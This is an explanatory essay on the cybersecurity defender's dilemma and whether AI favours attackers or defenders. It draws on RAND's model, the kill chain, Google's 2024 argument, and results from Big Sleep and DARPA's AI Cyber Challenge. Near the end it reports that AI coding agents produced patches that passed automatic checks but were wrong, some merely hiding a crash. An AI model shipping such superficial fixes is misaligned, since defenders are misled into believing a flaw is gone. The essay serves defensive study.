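# The defender's dilemma in cybersecurity and whether AI reverses it

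## What is the defender's dilemma, and how far is it true?

The defender's dilemma is the claim that an attacker on a computer system needs to succeed once while a defender must succeed every time. Security professionals have repeated it for more than twenty years, usually to explain why organisations that spend heavily on protection still suffer break-ins. In 2024 Google argued that artificial intelligence could reverse the dilemma. How much there is to reverse depends on how true the claim was, and it fits some parts of an attack much better than others.

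A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or its configuration that weakens security. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it usually writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. The patch gap is the time between when a patch is released and when it is installed on a given system. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no released patch yet.

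The defender's dilemma covers two different kinds of attack. An attacker may use a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet, or a flaw whose patch came out months ago but was never installed on the target machine. Better flaw-finding helps the defender only with zero-days, because the other flaw is already known.

### An old idea with a newer name

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated the problem with a numerical example. Suppose that a large product such as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. After a year Paddy has found one bug. Anderson says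 that Brian has found 100,000, with a 10 percent chance that Paddy's bug is among them, but Anderson's own inputs give 10,000 bugs and 1 percent, which is worse for Brian. Brian does ten thousand times as much testing as Paddy and still probably misses Paddy's bug, because there are so many bugs that the two of them tend to find different ones.

Anderson compared this to the Wild West, where lawmen had to defend every place outlaws might strike. He also considered what might help the defender. Perhaps only 1 percent of bugs matter for security, but Paddy could make up for that with a hundred helpers. A single fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) eliminates a whole type of memory error. Or designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough for someone to find every bug in it, though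 he doubted that vendors would accept the inconvenience to application developers. Much depends on how often two searchers find the same flaw, which RAND researchers later tried to estimate.

The phrase was in print by the end of 2002. O'Reilly's contents list for *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, includes a section called "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". Four principles are listed under it: the defender has to cover every point while the attacker picks the weakest, can prepare only for known attacks, can never relax, and has to follow rules that the attacker ignores.

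In a review of *Writing Secure Code*, Fred Cohen (2003) asked what rules the book meant, and took its principle about known attacks as a sign that it lacked a theory of design. The second criticism is fair, because a programmer who rules out a whole class of error also blocks attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which is the same way around the dilemma as Anderson's compiler.

### RAND's interviews and model

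*The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015) is the longest treatment of the subject. The three worked at RAND, a US research organisation, with sponsorship from the network equipment maker Juniper Networks. They began by interviewing 18 chief information security officers, the executives responsible for an organisation's computer security. One officer thought things might look better in two years and another said five, but the rest were deeply pessimistic. One said "It will get worse before it gets better", but was not sure that it would get better. Several observed that attackers shared intelligence and could get any skills they lacked from criminal markets.

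These interviews are weak evidence that attackers were winning. The authors found their interviewees through informal networks and their sponsor, eight of the 18 came from military services, and the book warns against drawing statistics from the answers. Security chiefs also have little to gain from telling a researcher that the threat is under control.

The model in the second half of the book is more useful because it puts the slogan in terms that one can calculate with. It contains 1,024 imaginary organisations, which differ in size, in how much they stand to lose, and in how diligently they use their security tools. Each one tries to minimise the sum of its losses from attacks and the cost of defending itself. It can train staff, buy tools, restrict phones and other smart devices on its network, or cut its most sensitive parts off from the Internet, and it extends each measure until going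 further would cost more than it saves. Contrary to the slogan, no organisation in the model tries to succeed every time, since perfect security would cost more than the break-ins.

Libicki and colleagues split defence into two probabilities. External hardness is the probability that no machine in the organisation is penetrated. Internal hardness is the probability that the organisation stops a penetration before it causes serious loss. In their model, attackers are a constant outside pressure and never change targets or respond to arrests, although some of the defenders' tools become less effective as they become popular.

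### The arithmetic of one weak machine

External hardness is the defender's dilemma written as a formula. The attacker tries every machine and one success is enough, so the defender needs all of them to hold. If each machine's fate is independent of the others', the chance that all hold is the product of their separate chances. In the base case a computer has a 0.9997 chance of holding out and a device, such as a phone or a smart thermostat, has a 0.99985 chance. There are half as many devices as computers. For an organisation with *C* computers:

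external hardness = 0.9997^C × 0.99985^(C/2)

With 300 computers and 150 devices, that comes to 0.914 × 0.978, or about 89 percent.

Libicki and colleagues report an external hardness of 89, 71, 36 and 5 percent for their four sizes of organisation, but don't state how many computers each size has. The counts used here are reconstructed from the appendices. Appendix B gives the formula, and Appendix C gives a base of 100 computers and a threefold increase per size class. If the smallest class is one step above the base, the counts are 300, 900, 2,700 and 8,100, which reproduce all four published figures. The last two columns below apply the same formula to different levels of risk.

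| Employees | Computers (reconstructed) | External hardness, base case | Risk per machine cut tenfold | Risk per machine tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | 300 | 89% | 99% | 71% |
| A few thousand | 900 | 71% | 97% | 36% |
| Tens of thousands | 2,700 | 36% | 90% | 5% |
| Hundreds of thousands | 8,100 | 5% | 74% | 0.01% |

Even a low risk of 3 in 10,000 per computer means about three penetrated machines on average across 8,100 computers and 4,050 devices. The chance of having none is then roughly 5 percent. This is why security chiefs commonly advise very large organisations to assume that intruders are already inside.

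The table also suggests what a reversal would take. Only the average number of penetrated machines matters, so cutting the risk per machine tenfold helps as much as removing nine machines in ten. It raises the largest organisations' figure from 5 to about 74 percent. The risk would have to fall 27-fold for them to match the smallest organisations' 89 percent. Tripling the risk moves every organisation down one class. A technology that raised or lowered the risk per machine by a factor of three or ten would therefore greatly change large organisations' position.

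Libicki and colleagues halved and doubled the risk for computers in their model, and the gap in losses remained even after organisations did everything they could with training, tools and restrictions. Those measures reduce losses but are expensive, costing between a third and 40 percent of the losses they prevent (the book's summary and its model chapter give different figures). Better software reduced losses more, for less money, but organisations depend on others to write it.

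These results come from a model, which Libicki and colleagues describe as a source of insight rather than prediction. They chose the threefold step between size classes because making computers strictly proportional to employees left small organisations invulnerable or large ones defenceless. In the base case, software improves each year while the number of machines grows, and the two effects roughly cancel over ten years. At the start, 80 percent of penetrations come through computers; by the end, 70 percent come through devices. Libicki and colleagues remark that defenders would eventually gain the upper hand if software and networks stopped changing, which suggests that the dilemma is due in good part to the regular release of new code.

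Penetration is only half of the story, since an intruder on one laptop has not yet stolen or destroyed much. The expected loss is:

expected loss = value at risk × (1 − external hardness) × (1 − internal hardness)

This follows the book's verbal definition, under which a hardness of 1 means that no attack gets through. The printed equation multiplies by the two hardness values themselves and appears to omit the "1 −"; taken literally, it would assign the greatest losses to the best-defended organisations. (An appendix adds to the muddle by using "internal hardness" for the share of penetrations that do get through.)

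In the model, defenders have weak protection once an intruder is inside. A tool of average quality, used by the least diligent organisation, stops 1.25 percent of penetrations, so ten such tools together stop about 12 percent. With this internal hardness of 12 percent and an external hardness of 5 percent, an organisation should expect to lose about 84 percent of its value at risk. The pessimistic result for large organisations therefore depends on two assumptions that can be challenged: that machines are compromised independently, and that little stops an intruder afterwards.

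### Machines do not fail one at a time

Real organisations run the same operating system and browser on thousands of machines, so those machines share the same flaws. In the extreme case, leaving devices aside, all 8,100 computers are identical, and an attack penetrates either all of them, with the same probability of 0.0003, or none. The chance that no computer is penetrated is then 99.97 percent, compared with 9 percent when each is penetrated independently. The average number of penetrated computers is still about 2.4, because the rare successful attack penetrates all 8,100. Real organisations fall somewhere between these two cases, so multiplying independent odds overstates how often a large organisation suffers some penetration and understates how bad the worst penetrations are.

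For a whole economy, the bigger worry is that many systems will fail at once. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, drew this lesson from Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software that many web servers used. The essay argued that "only monocultures enable Internet-scale failure" and used the statisticians' term "common mode failure" for many things breaking together from one cause.

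Shared software also helps defenders, which the slogan leaves out. Once someone finds a flaw and writes a patch, the same patch fixes every machine that installs it. Defenders then need to install it quickly, because attacks tend to spike after a flaw is disclosed. A defender who finds flaws quickly but installs patches slowly may benefit little.

Attackers also have limited resources. Libicki and colleagues assume in their discussion, though not in their equations, that criminals weigh the effort of breaking in against the likely takings. The claim that a defender must succeed every time therefore badly describes the position of a dental practice facing a criminal who tries many targets, because the practice only has to be more trouble to break into than it is worth. The claim fits a defence contractor fairly well if a foreign intelligence service has singled it out, since the contractor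 then has to be almost impenetrable.

### The intruder's dilemma

Richard Bejtlich (2009), a security practitioner, reversed the defender's dilemma in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. In what he called the "Intruder's Dilemma", an intruder leaves signs, and the defender needs to detect only one of them to start a response. He granted that in most places an intruder with one foothold could quickly take over the rest. But each further system the intruder touches adds to the chance of discovery, so having thousands of machines can help a defender inside the perimeter, even though it makes the perimeter harder to defend.

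The arithmetic is encouraging for defenders. Suppose an intruder who gets in must take ten more steps, such as stealing passwords, moving to other machines, finding the valuable files and copying them out, and has a 20 percent chance of being detected at each one. The chance of completing all ten unseen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If the defender always reacted in time, internal hardness would be 89 percent. The largest organisations in RAND's model would then face about a 10 percent chance of serious loss instead of 95 percent, which is roughly the risk that the smallest organisations face with no internal defence.

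Three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin extended the argument to cover the stages before the break-in. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drew on intrusions that their company's response team had seen between 2004 and 2010 and described an attack as a "kill chain" of seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching a target.
2. Weaponization: packing an exploit into a file.
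3. Delivery: getting the file to the victim, often by email.
4. Exploitation: triggering the code.
5. Installation: planting software that keeps the intruder's access open.
6. Command and control: connecting back to the intruder.
7. Actions on objectives: usually, taking data.

An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack, so a defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders", which directly contradicts the dilemma.

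Their example follows one group through three attempts in seven months. In December the defenders spotted the booby-trapped file and blocked its delivery, and in doing so discovered a zero-day exploit they had no protection against. In March the group returned with the same exploit but a new kind of file and a new delivery route. The earlier defences missed both, but at least one other defence worked. By June the defenders had layers of protection from the second stage to the sixth. The zero-day helped the attackers less than one might expect, because the other parts of the attack had to work as well.

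The argument depends on intruders reusing tools and infrastructure, which lets defenders detect them. Intruders do this because building new ones for every attempt is expensive, so anything that made new tools cheap would weaken the argument.

It also depends on someone watching the network. Bejtlich stressed that detection requires visibility, which security teams often lack because they do not own the computers. The ten-step calculation assumes that the risk at each step is independent of the others. RAND's calculation made the same assumption about machines, but here it favours the defender. Suppose that half of all intruders work in parts of the network where nobody keeps logs, and that the other half run a 40 percent risk of detection at each step. The average risk per step is still 20 percent, but the chance of going unseen rises from 11 percent to about 50 percent, because the intruders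 in the unlogged parts face no risk. A defender therefore gains more from monitoring the unwatched parts of the network than from improving alarms in places that already have them.

By October 2025 both halves of the argument had reached the official literature. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *First Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, set the attacker's need for one flaw beside the attacker's need for several actions, each of them a chance of detection. They called it unclear how the offence-defence balance would evolve as AI improves. (The term means how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them.)

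Time matters as much as the number of steps. A month after his first post, Bejtlich conceded in TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) that intruders are harder to detect the less time they stay and the less data they take. He thought this was still good for defenders, because hurried intruders steal less. That is fairly reassuring against spies who want months of correspondence, but little help against an extortionist who needs one afternoon to encrypt the file servers.

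## Why did Google argue that AI could reverse it, and does the argument hold?

In February 2024 Google argued that AI gives defenders their best chance of escaping the defender's dilemma because it makes flaws easier to find and security expertise easier to get, both of which have been scarce. Easier discovery helps defenders who can find most of the flaws in a product and get the fixes installed quickly, but it helps attackers if they have the same tools and the fixes arrive late.

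Google published *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) without naming an individual author. Phil Venables, chief information security officer of Google Cloud, and Royal Hansen, Google's vice president of engineering for privacy, safety and security, launched it in *How AI can strengthen digital security* (2024) on 16 February, just before that year's Munich Security Conference. Google sells both AI and security services, so it had a commercial interest in many of the policies it recommended.

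### Google's diagnosis and its remedies

Google traced the dilemma to three causes. The engineers who designed the internet's core protocols wanted data to get through reliably and put little emphasis on checking who was sending it. Software has since grown in layers, each of which hides the complexity underneath without removing it, and flaws arise where the layers interact. Finally, attackers have advantages in resources, attention and information.

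Most of the millions of organisations worth attacking have no IT staff. Large companies do, but their staff must sort through large volumes of alerts and prepare for dozens of kinds of attack, while an attacker can concentrate on one company or wait for a mistake. An attacker who finds a zero-day can also keep it secret for years. More than 40 percent of the zero-days that Google discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws, which suggests that defenders often fix one instance of an error and miss similar ones.

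Google proposed using AI to manage complexity by explaining large codebases, spotting wrong settings and steering programmers towards safer designs. It also suggested that AI might eventually help rewrite old components in memory-safe languages, which rule out a whole class of serious errors, much as Anderson's improved compiler would.

AI could also give every organisation competent security help. Google reasoned that every attacker has at least some skill while many organisations have none, so the organisations have more to gain. It cited early studies in which inexperienced workers benefited most from AI.

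But inexperienced criminals could benefit too. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI reduces the skill, cost and time needed to exploit flaws, which gives average criminals an outsized advantage. Google had itself predicted that AI would help attackers with limited resources, as ready-made attack toolkits such as Metasploit already did. Its comparison covers existing attackers, and it did not estimate how many more there would be once attacking took less skill.

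Google made three recommendations:

- Secure AI from the ground up, including the ordinary software and hardware around a model.
- Empower defenders over attackers. Governments should let companies train models on public data, encourage AI security tools in critical infrastructure, and not require that users be able to opt out of them.
- Advance research cooperation, with more work on defences to balance the many papers about attacks.

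Google warned that without careful intervention, AI could produce "yet another arms race" and prolong the dilemma far into the future.

Google supported its argument with its own results, which are now mainly of historical interest. Its Gemini model had fixed hundreds of bugs, 15 percent of those found by its sanitizers, which are tools that flag errors such as misuse of memory while a program runs. Gemini had also written new tests for open-source projects that exercised up to 30 percent more of their code. Using AI, Google's incident-response teams had cut the time they spent on written analysis by 51 percent. These figures suggest that AI was already useful to a very capable defender. They don't show whether it helps defenders more than attackers, which Google's larger claim depends on.

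### A simple model of finding and patching

Google's boldest claim was that AI advances in finding flaws "will benefit defenders more than attackers", whereas some commentators feared they would lead to more zero-day attacks. Google offered no calculation, but argued that finding and disclosing flaws has consistently made products safer, and that software makers could run AI on their code before release, which would keep some flaws from ever reaching users.

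A simple model can show when the claim would be true. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a product has *N* flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them, independently of each other. Of the flaws that defenders find, they patch a share *u* in time, meaning that users install the fix before an attack. Attackers find *N* × *p* flaws, and the chance that defenders have closed any one of these is *u* × *p*. The attackers are left with:

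usable flaws = N × p × (1 − u × p)

For a product with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share patched in time (*u*) | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% | Each side finds all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 25% | 9.75 | 43.75 | 69.75 | 75 |

In the top row, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders miss most of the flaws that attackers find when each side finds a tenth of the total, but they find most of them when each side finds nine-tenths.

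Slow patching weakens or removes the second half of that pattern, in which the attackers' stock falls. The stock peaks when *p* equals 1/(2*u*). If *u* is one half or less, *p* can never pass that point, so better discovery on both sides never reduces the stock. Even if defenders patch 80 percent of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, attackers have 20 usable flaws when both sides find everything, compared with about 9 when each side finds a tenth. Defenders would have to patch about 91 percent in time to bring the number back down to 9.

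Google had an answer to this, because it expected AI to speed up patching as well. It described a "digital immune system" in which AI finds a flaw, then writes, tests and installs the fix. In the model's terms, *p* and *u* would rise together. Google acknowledged that no complete system like this existed yet.

Google also wanted defenders to have better models than attackers, which would help even when patching is slow. If attackers keep finding 10 of every 100 flaws while defenders improve from finding 10 to finding 90, the number attackers can exploit falls from 9 to 1 when defenders patch everything they find in time, and from 9.5 to 5.5 when they patch half of it in time. Google thought defenders had such a lead in 2024, because a security company can learn from the networks of hundreds or thousands of customers. It called the lead fragile, since attackers might steal the models or build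 better ones.

### The published version of the argument

If defenders patch everything in time, the illustration matches a model that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already published. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into a conflict. They let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, and neither has yet found everything, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

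expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

When both sides put in equal effort, the number rises and then falls as that effort grows, as in the top row of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find it in ground invasions too. An army that can defend only half its border leaves gaps for the invader, so defending the whole border is much more than twice as valuable.

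The formula also implies that an attacker must spend *N*/(*N* − *D*) units to expect to find one zero-day. In a system with ten flaws, that is 1 unit if the defender has found none, 2 if the defender has found five, and 10 if the defender has found nine. The defender's first five finds double what the attacker must spend, and the next four multiply it by five, so a defender who stops halfway gets little of the benefit.

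Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that a flaw stops being a zero-day once a defender finds it, that nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently of each other. They reported that the basic pattern held when they allowed for correlated discoveries or diminishing returns. Late patches can eliminate this pattern, as the lower rows of the table show. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous, but thought the long-term effect would clearly favour defenders if tools found a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

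### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Rediscovery means independently finding a vulnerability that someone else has already found. If it is rare, a defender who finds and fixes a flaw will seldom take one away from an attacker. The security researcher Eric Rescorla gave this reason in 2005 when he argued that defensive searching does little to reduce attackers' supply of zero-days.

Libicki and colleagues used data on web browsers to estimate that roughly 10 percent of flaws are independently found by a second finder within a year. In Firefox's programme for rewarding people who report flaws, between 2.7 and 4.7 percent of the flaws had two independent finders. Patches took about 120 days on average, roughly a third of a year, so those figures correspond to about 8 to 14 percent a year.

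They described this as a half-life of ten years, but if 10 percent of the remaining secret flaws are rediscovered each year, half will have been rediscovered after about 6.6 years. Ten years is closer to the average time before a flaw is rediscovered. The estimate also assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, that the software doesn't change, and that nobody reveals a flaw by using it in an attack.

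Other research they cite put the half-life at ten months at most. An attacker with 100 secret flaws would still have 90 after a year on the first estimate and no more than about 44 on the second. After five years, the numbers would be 59 and fewer than 2. RAND returned to the question in 2017 in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which supported the view that rediscovery is uncommon. Garfinkel and Dafoe called it the most sophisticated analysis up to then, though not conclusive.

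All of this evidence predates current AI models. If attackers and defenders use similar models on the same code, they may find the same flaws much more often, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that this would favour defenders. In the illustration above, if both sides find exactly the same flaws and defenders patch 80 percent in time, attackers have 2 usable flaws instead of 9 when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, and 18 instead of 25 when each finds nine-tenths. The overlap helps defenders at every rate of discovery, but attackers still have more usable flaws as discovery improves, because a fifth of the flaws found are not patched in time.

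Attackers can also try to avoid the overlap. Libicki and colleagues observed that people are especially likely to find the same bugs when they use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random or invalid input until it malfunctions. The best researchers treat fuzzing as a starting point and develop a sense of which bugs others will miss. A well-funded intelligence agency could do the same with AI, running the common tools first and then searching for bugs where those tools perform badly.

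### Whether flaws run out

Defenders can find nearly all flaws only if the supply is limited. The evidence that Libicki and colleagues gathered is mildly encouraging for old code. Ozment and Schechter found in 2006 that reports of flaws in the original code of a Unix operating system declined over time, although the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. Rescorla's data gave only weak support for the idea that flaws run out. At a hacking contest in 2014, the head of the security company Vupen said that his team had needed 60 million test cases to find one zero-day in Firefox, which suggests that the easy ones had already been found.

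Software also seemed to be getting harder to attack with each new version. Computers running the old Windows XP were infected six times as often as those running later versions, though some of that gap may be because people who keep old systems are careless in other ways. Nobody at the 2014 contest won the $150,000 prize for a particularly difficult attack on Windows 8.1.

But programmers keep adding flaws. Updates introduced both the Heartbleed flaw in encryption software and a serious flaw in Apple's software for secure connections. Suppose that programmers add 20 flaws a year to a product and defenders remove a tenth of the existing ones each year. The total settles at 200. If AI lets defenders remove half each year, it settles at 40. If AI also triples the number of new flaws, because programmers write three times as much code, it settles at 120. Defenders are still better off than before,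 because removal speeds up fivefold while the supply of new flaws only triples. If the supply grew more than fivefold, the total would settle above 200.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then asked how AI might change each. He expects AI to create "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Google had also conceded that AI would add to complexity unless somebody intervened, but it argues that AI can make each product safer before release. Which effect is larger depends on how much code people produce with AI and how carefully they check it, and neither Google nor Lohn quantified this.

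Lohn concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. In his shorter brief for CSET, he wrote that defenders could gain more than attackers, provided that AI does their work reliably and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then use their control over their own systems to slow attackers down. He also warned that the AI components may be vulnerable, and that an organisation that removes its manual controls may cope badly during an attack.

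### The case that attackers gain more

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) disagreed with Google about the near future. It surveyed how far AI had spread through each stage of attack and defence as of April 2025. Attackers were using AI against people on a large scale, through phishing and faked voices or video, but most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations. Defenders were using AI to test systems and detect intrusions. The survey found no demonstrated effect on developing and deploying fixes beyond research and a few isolated cases. It concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term but could later favour defenders if they coordinated.

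Their survey is a snapshot of a field that has changed quickly, but the reasons for this position don't depend on any particular model. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the main ones. One is the defender's dilemma itself, and another is that defenders take longer to deploy fixes and pay more for them, especially in places like hospitals. Attackers can also tolerate a tool that often fails, while defenders have to keep their systems running.

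AI is often unreliable, so it matters a great deal how much failure each side can tolerate. If an AI exploit works 5 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. If an AI-written patch has a 5 percent chance of breaking the system it is meant to protect, a defender who installs 50 of them has a 92 percent chance of at least one breakdown. Defenders therefore have to test patches before installing them, which takes time. Each attempt does give the defender another chance to detect the attacker, but only where somebody is watching.

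*Cybersecurity AI* disputes the conclusion with results from live contests in which AI agents attacked opponents' systems while defending their own. When the researchers counted only defences that kept the system available, they found no statistically significant difference between success in defending and in breaking in. They interpreted this as near-parity, but it is weak evidence for that because a test can miss a real difference. They also acknowledged that the contests leave out the long patching delays of real organisations. Still, the contests suggest that AI does not inherently favour attack when both sides can act immediately.

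Another objection is cost. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the most capable AI may need so much computing power that defenders can't afford to run it on all their systems, while an attacker can afford to run it on one part. For widely used software, the maker can pay for one search for flaws and send the fix to all its customers. But an organisation with custom-built software has to pay for the whole search itself.

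An essay published on Lawfare supports Google's argument on the grounds that attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI models are much better at detection. This is a good reason to expect AI to help catch intruders who are already inside a network. It applies less to finding zero-days, because attackers and defenders search code for flaws in much the same way.

### Organisations that adopt defences late

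Most of these arguments assume that defenders respond when the threat grows, but Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many organisations don't. They call these organisations "trailing-edge organizations", meaning firms with old software, few security staff and slow procedures. They cite a British government survey in which only 40 percent of businesses used two-factor authentication, 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year, and 32 percent had a policy of installing updates within two weeks.

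Small firms have often escaped attack because they weren't worth the trouble. Suppose that one attempt in ten on a small firm succeeds and brings in $20,000, so that an attempt is worth $2,000 on average. A criminal who spends $5,000 on skilled labour for each attempt loses money. If AI cuts that cost to $500, each attempt makes an average profit of $1,500. The firm is then worth attacking even though its defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone add that AI could make attackers harder to identify, so the threat of arrest would deter them less.

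Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of a widely used web component announced a flaw in it. Equifax began patching at once but missed one old application. Intruders got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Being better at finding flaws would not have prevented this, because the flaw was already public and had a patch. Murphy and Stone think an AI system that kept a list of the company's software would probably have found the forgotten application. But years earlier an internal audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching, and Equifax had not finished either.

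Murphy and Stone accept much of Google's case for well-run companies. They expect AI code review to reduce the number of bugs per line, and AI monitoring to eventually give defenders who invest enough a decisive advantage over intruders. They doubt that faster fixes from software makers will matter much by themselves, because makers already meet the 90-day deadline for nearly all the flaws that Google's Project Zero team reports to them, and the delay that hurts trailing-edge firms comes after the fix is released.

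Google anticipated part of this objection. It wanted AI security built into browsers, devices and cloud services so that small organisations would not have to buy or run anything, and it noted that cloud providers already install patches for their customers. Murphy and Stone agree that firms will benefit indirectly when their suppliers improve. Those benefits don't extend to software a firm wrote for itself, or to equipment whose maker has closed, which is why some products affected by Heartbleed were never fixed. A dental practice that keeps its records with a large cloud provider could gain a good deal from Google's plan without doing anything. But a manufacturer that runs its factory on twenty-year-old custom software would have to pay for any fixes itself, and might not do so until after an attack.

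## How good has AI become at finding and fixing flaws?

AI now finds large numbers of serious flaws, even in software that experts have tested for decades, and it can write correct patches for many of them. But fixes come much more slowly than discoveries, except where the organisation running the AI also owns the code.

Published totals need careful reading because "flaws found by AI" may mean suspected flaws that a tool has reported, flaws that somebody has confirmed, or flaws that developers have patched. Finding a flaw makes users safer only once they install a patch for it.

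### Google's Big Sleep

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Project Zero and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built an agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws. The researchers narrowed the search by giving it a recent change to a program and asking it to look for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. The agent reads the code, writes an input that might trigger a flaw, runs the program and examines the result in a debugger.

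Google Project Zero (2024) described the first real-world flaw found by the AI agent Big Sleep, in the widely used database software SQLite. SQLite used the value −1 as a special marker in a field that normally holds a column number. One function treated the marker as an ordinary column number and wrote to the wrong part of memory. The agent's first test failed because it needed a module that wasn't installed, so the agent switched to a built-in feature and crashed the program with a one-line query. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before the flawed code had appeared in an official release, so no user had to install a patch.

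The researchers then failed to find the same flaw by fuzzing for 150 hours of processor time, but they thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They didn't report how many other changes the agent had examined without finding anything, so the result shows that an agent could find such a flaw but not how often it would.

In July 2025, Google's *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) reported that Big Sleep had found an SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about, and that Google had stopped them before they could exploit it. Techzine reported that Google's threat analysts had seen signs that somebody was preparing to exploit a flaw but couldn't tell which one.

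If Google's account is right, it used clues about the attackers to search for a flaw they had already found. But Google refused to give SecurityWeek technical details, so outsiders can't judge how much the clues revealed or how close the attack was.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 to get teams to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as the data-transfer tool curl. They wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. In some tasks the flaw could be anywhere in the program, and in others it was in a recent change.

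*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the contest's records and the finalists' code. A system earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed with an input that made the program misbehave, and up to 6 for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. It could also earn points for judging whether another tool's alert was genuine. It could gain up to 7 points for correctly linking a flaw to its patch and any related alert, or lose up to 7 for a wrong link. Late submissions earned less, and so did systems that submitted many wrong answers.

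Seven of 42 teams reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent) across 54 million lines of code. DARPA first reported 77 and 61 percent because it had counted 70 planted flaws. Both sets of percentages combine the teams' results, counting a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so they overstate what a defender could expect from one system. A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

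DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, counting each successful submission of any kind as a task, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, which works out to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one patched. That spending covered seven teams searching the same code.

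The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. The finalists patched about 80 percent of the planted flaws they found but only about half of the real ones.

Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on them under good conditions, it found 34 of the 63, including three-quarters of those in C programs. But six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Language models helped most when a recent change hinted at where to look, or when the input had to satisfy complicated rules to reach the flaw.

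The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, partly because its system kept working throughout the final. The second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and produced nothing more after its main computer ran out of memory.

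AIxCC is good evidence that software can find and repair flaws without human help. It is weaker evidence about security in practice, because the organisers supplied much of the testing machinery and the teams were not racing against attackers. Showing that a program crashes is also easier than producing a working exploit.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two coding agents the details of each crash and asked them for patches. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but security experts who read them judged 20 (38 percent) wrong. The experts also judged 26 of 57 patches wrong from a simpler agent built for patching. The two top-scoring systems in the contest did better, with between 16 and 21 percent of their patches incorrect.

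Some of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others changed what the program did, such as one that made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A patch that only hides the crash is particularly dangerous, because the defender believes the flaw is gone when an attacker may still reach it another way.

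Google's repair agent, CodeMender, tries to catch such mistakes before a developer sees the patch. It uses a debugger and other analysis tools to look for the root cause, then tests its patch and has a second language model compare the old code with the new. In one case the crash report pointed to a memory error, but the mistake was in how the program tracked elements while reading an XML file. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so that count reflects their work as well as the agent's and doesn't measure the agent's own error rate.

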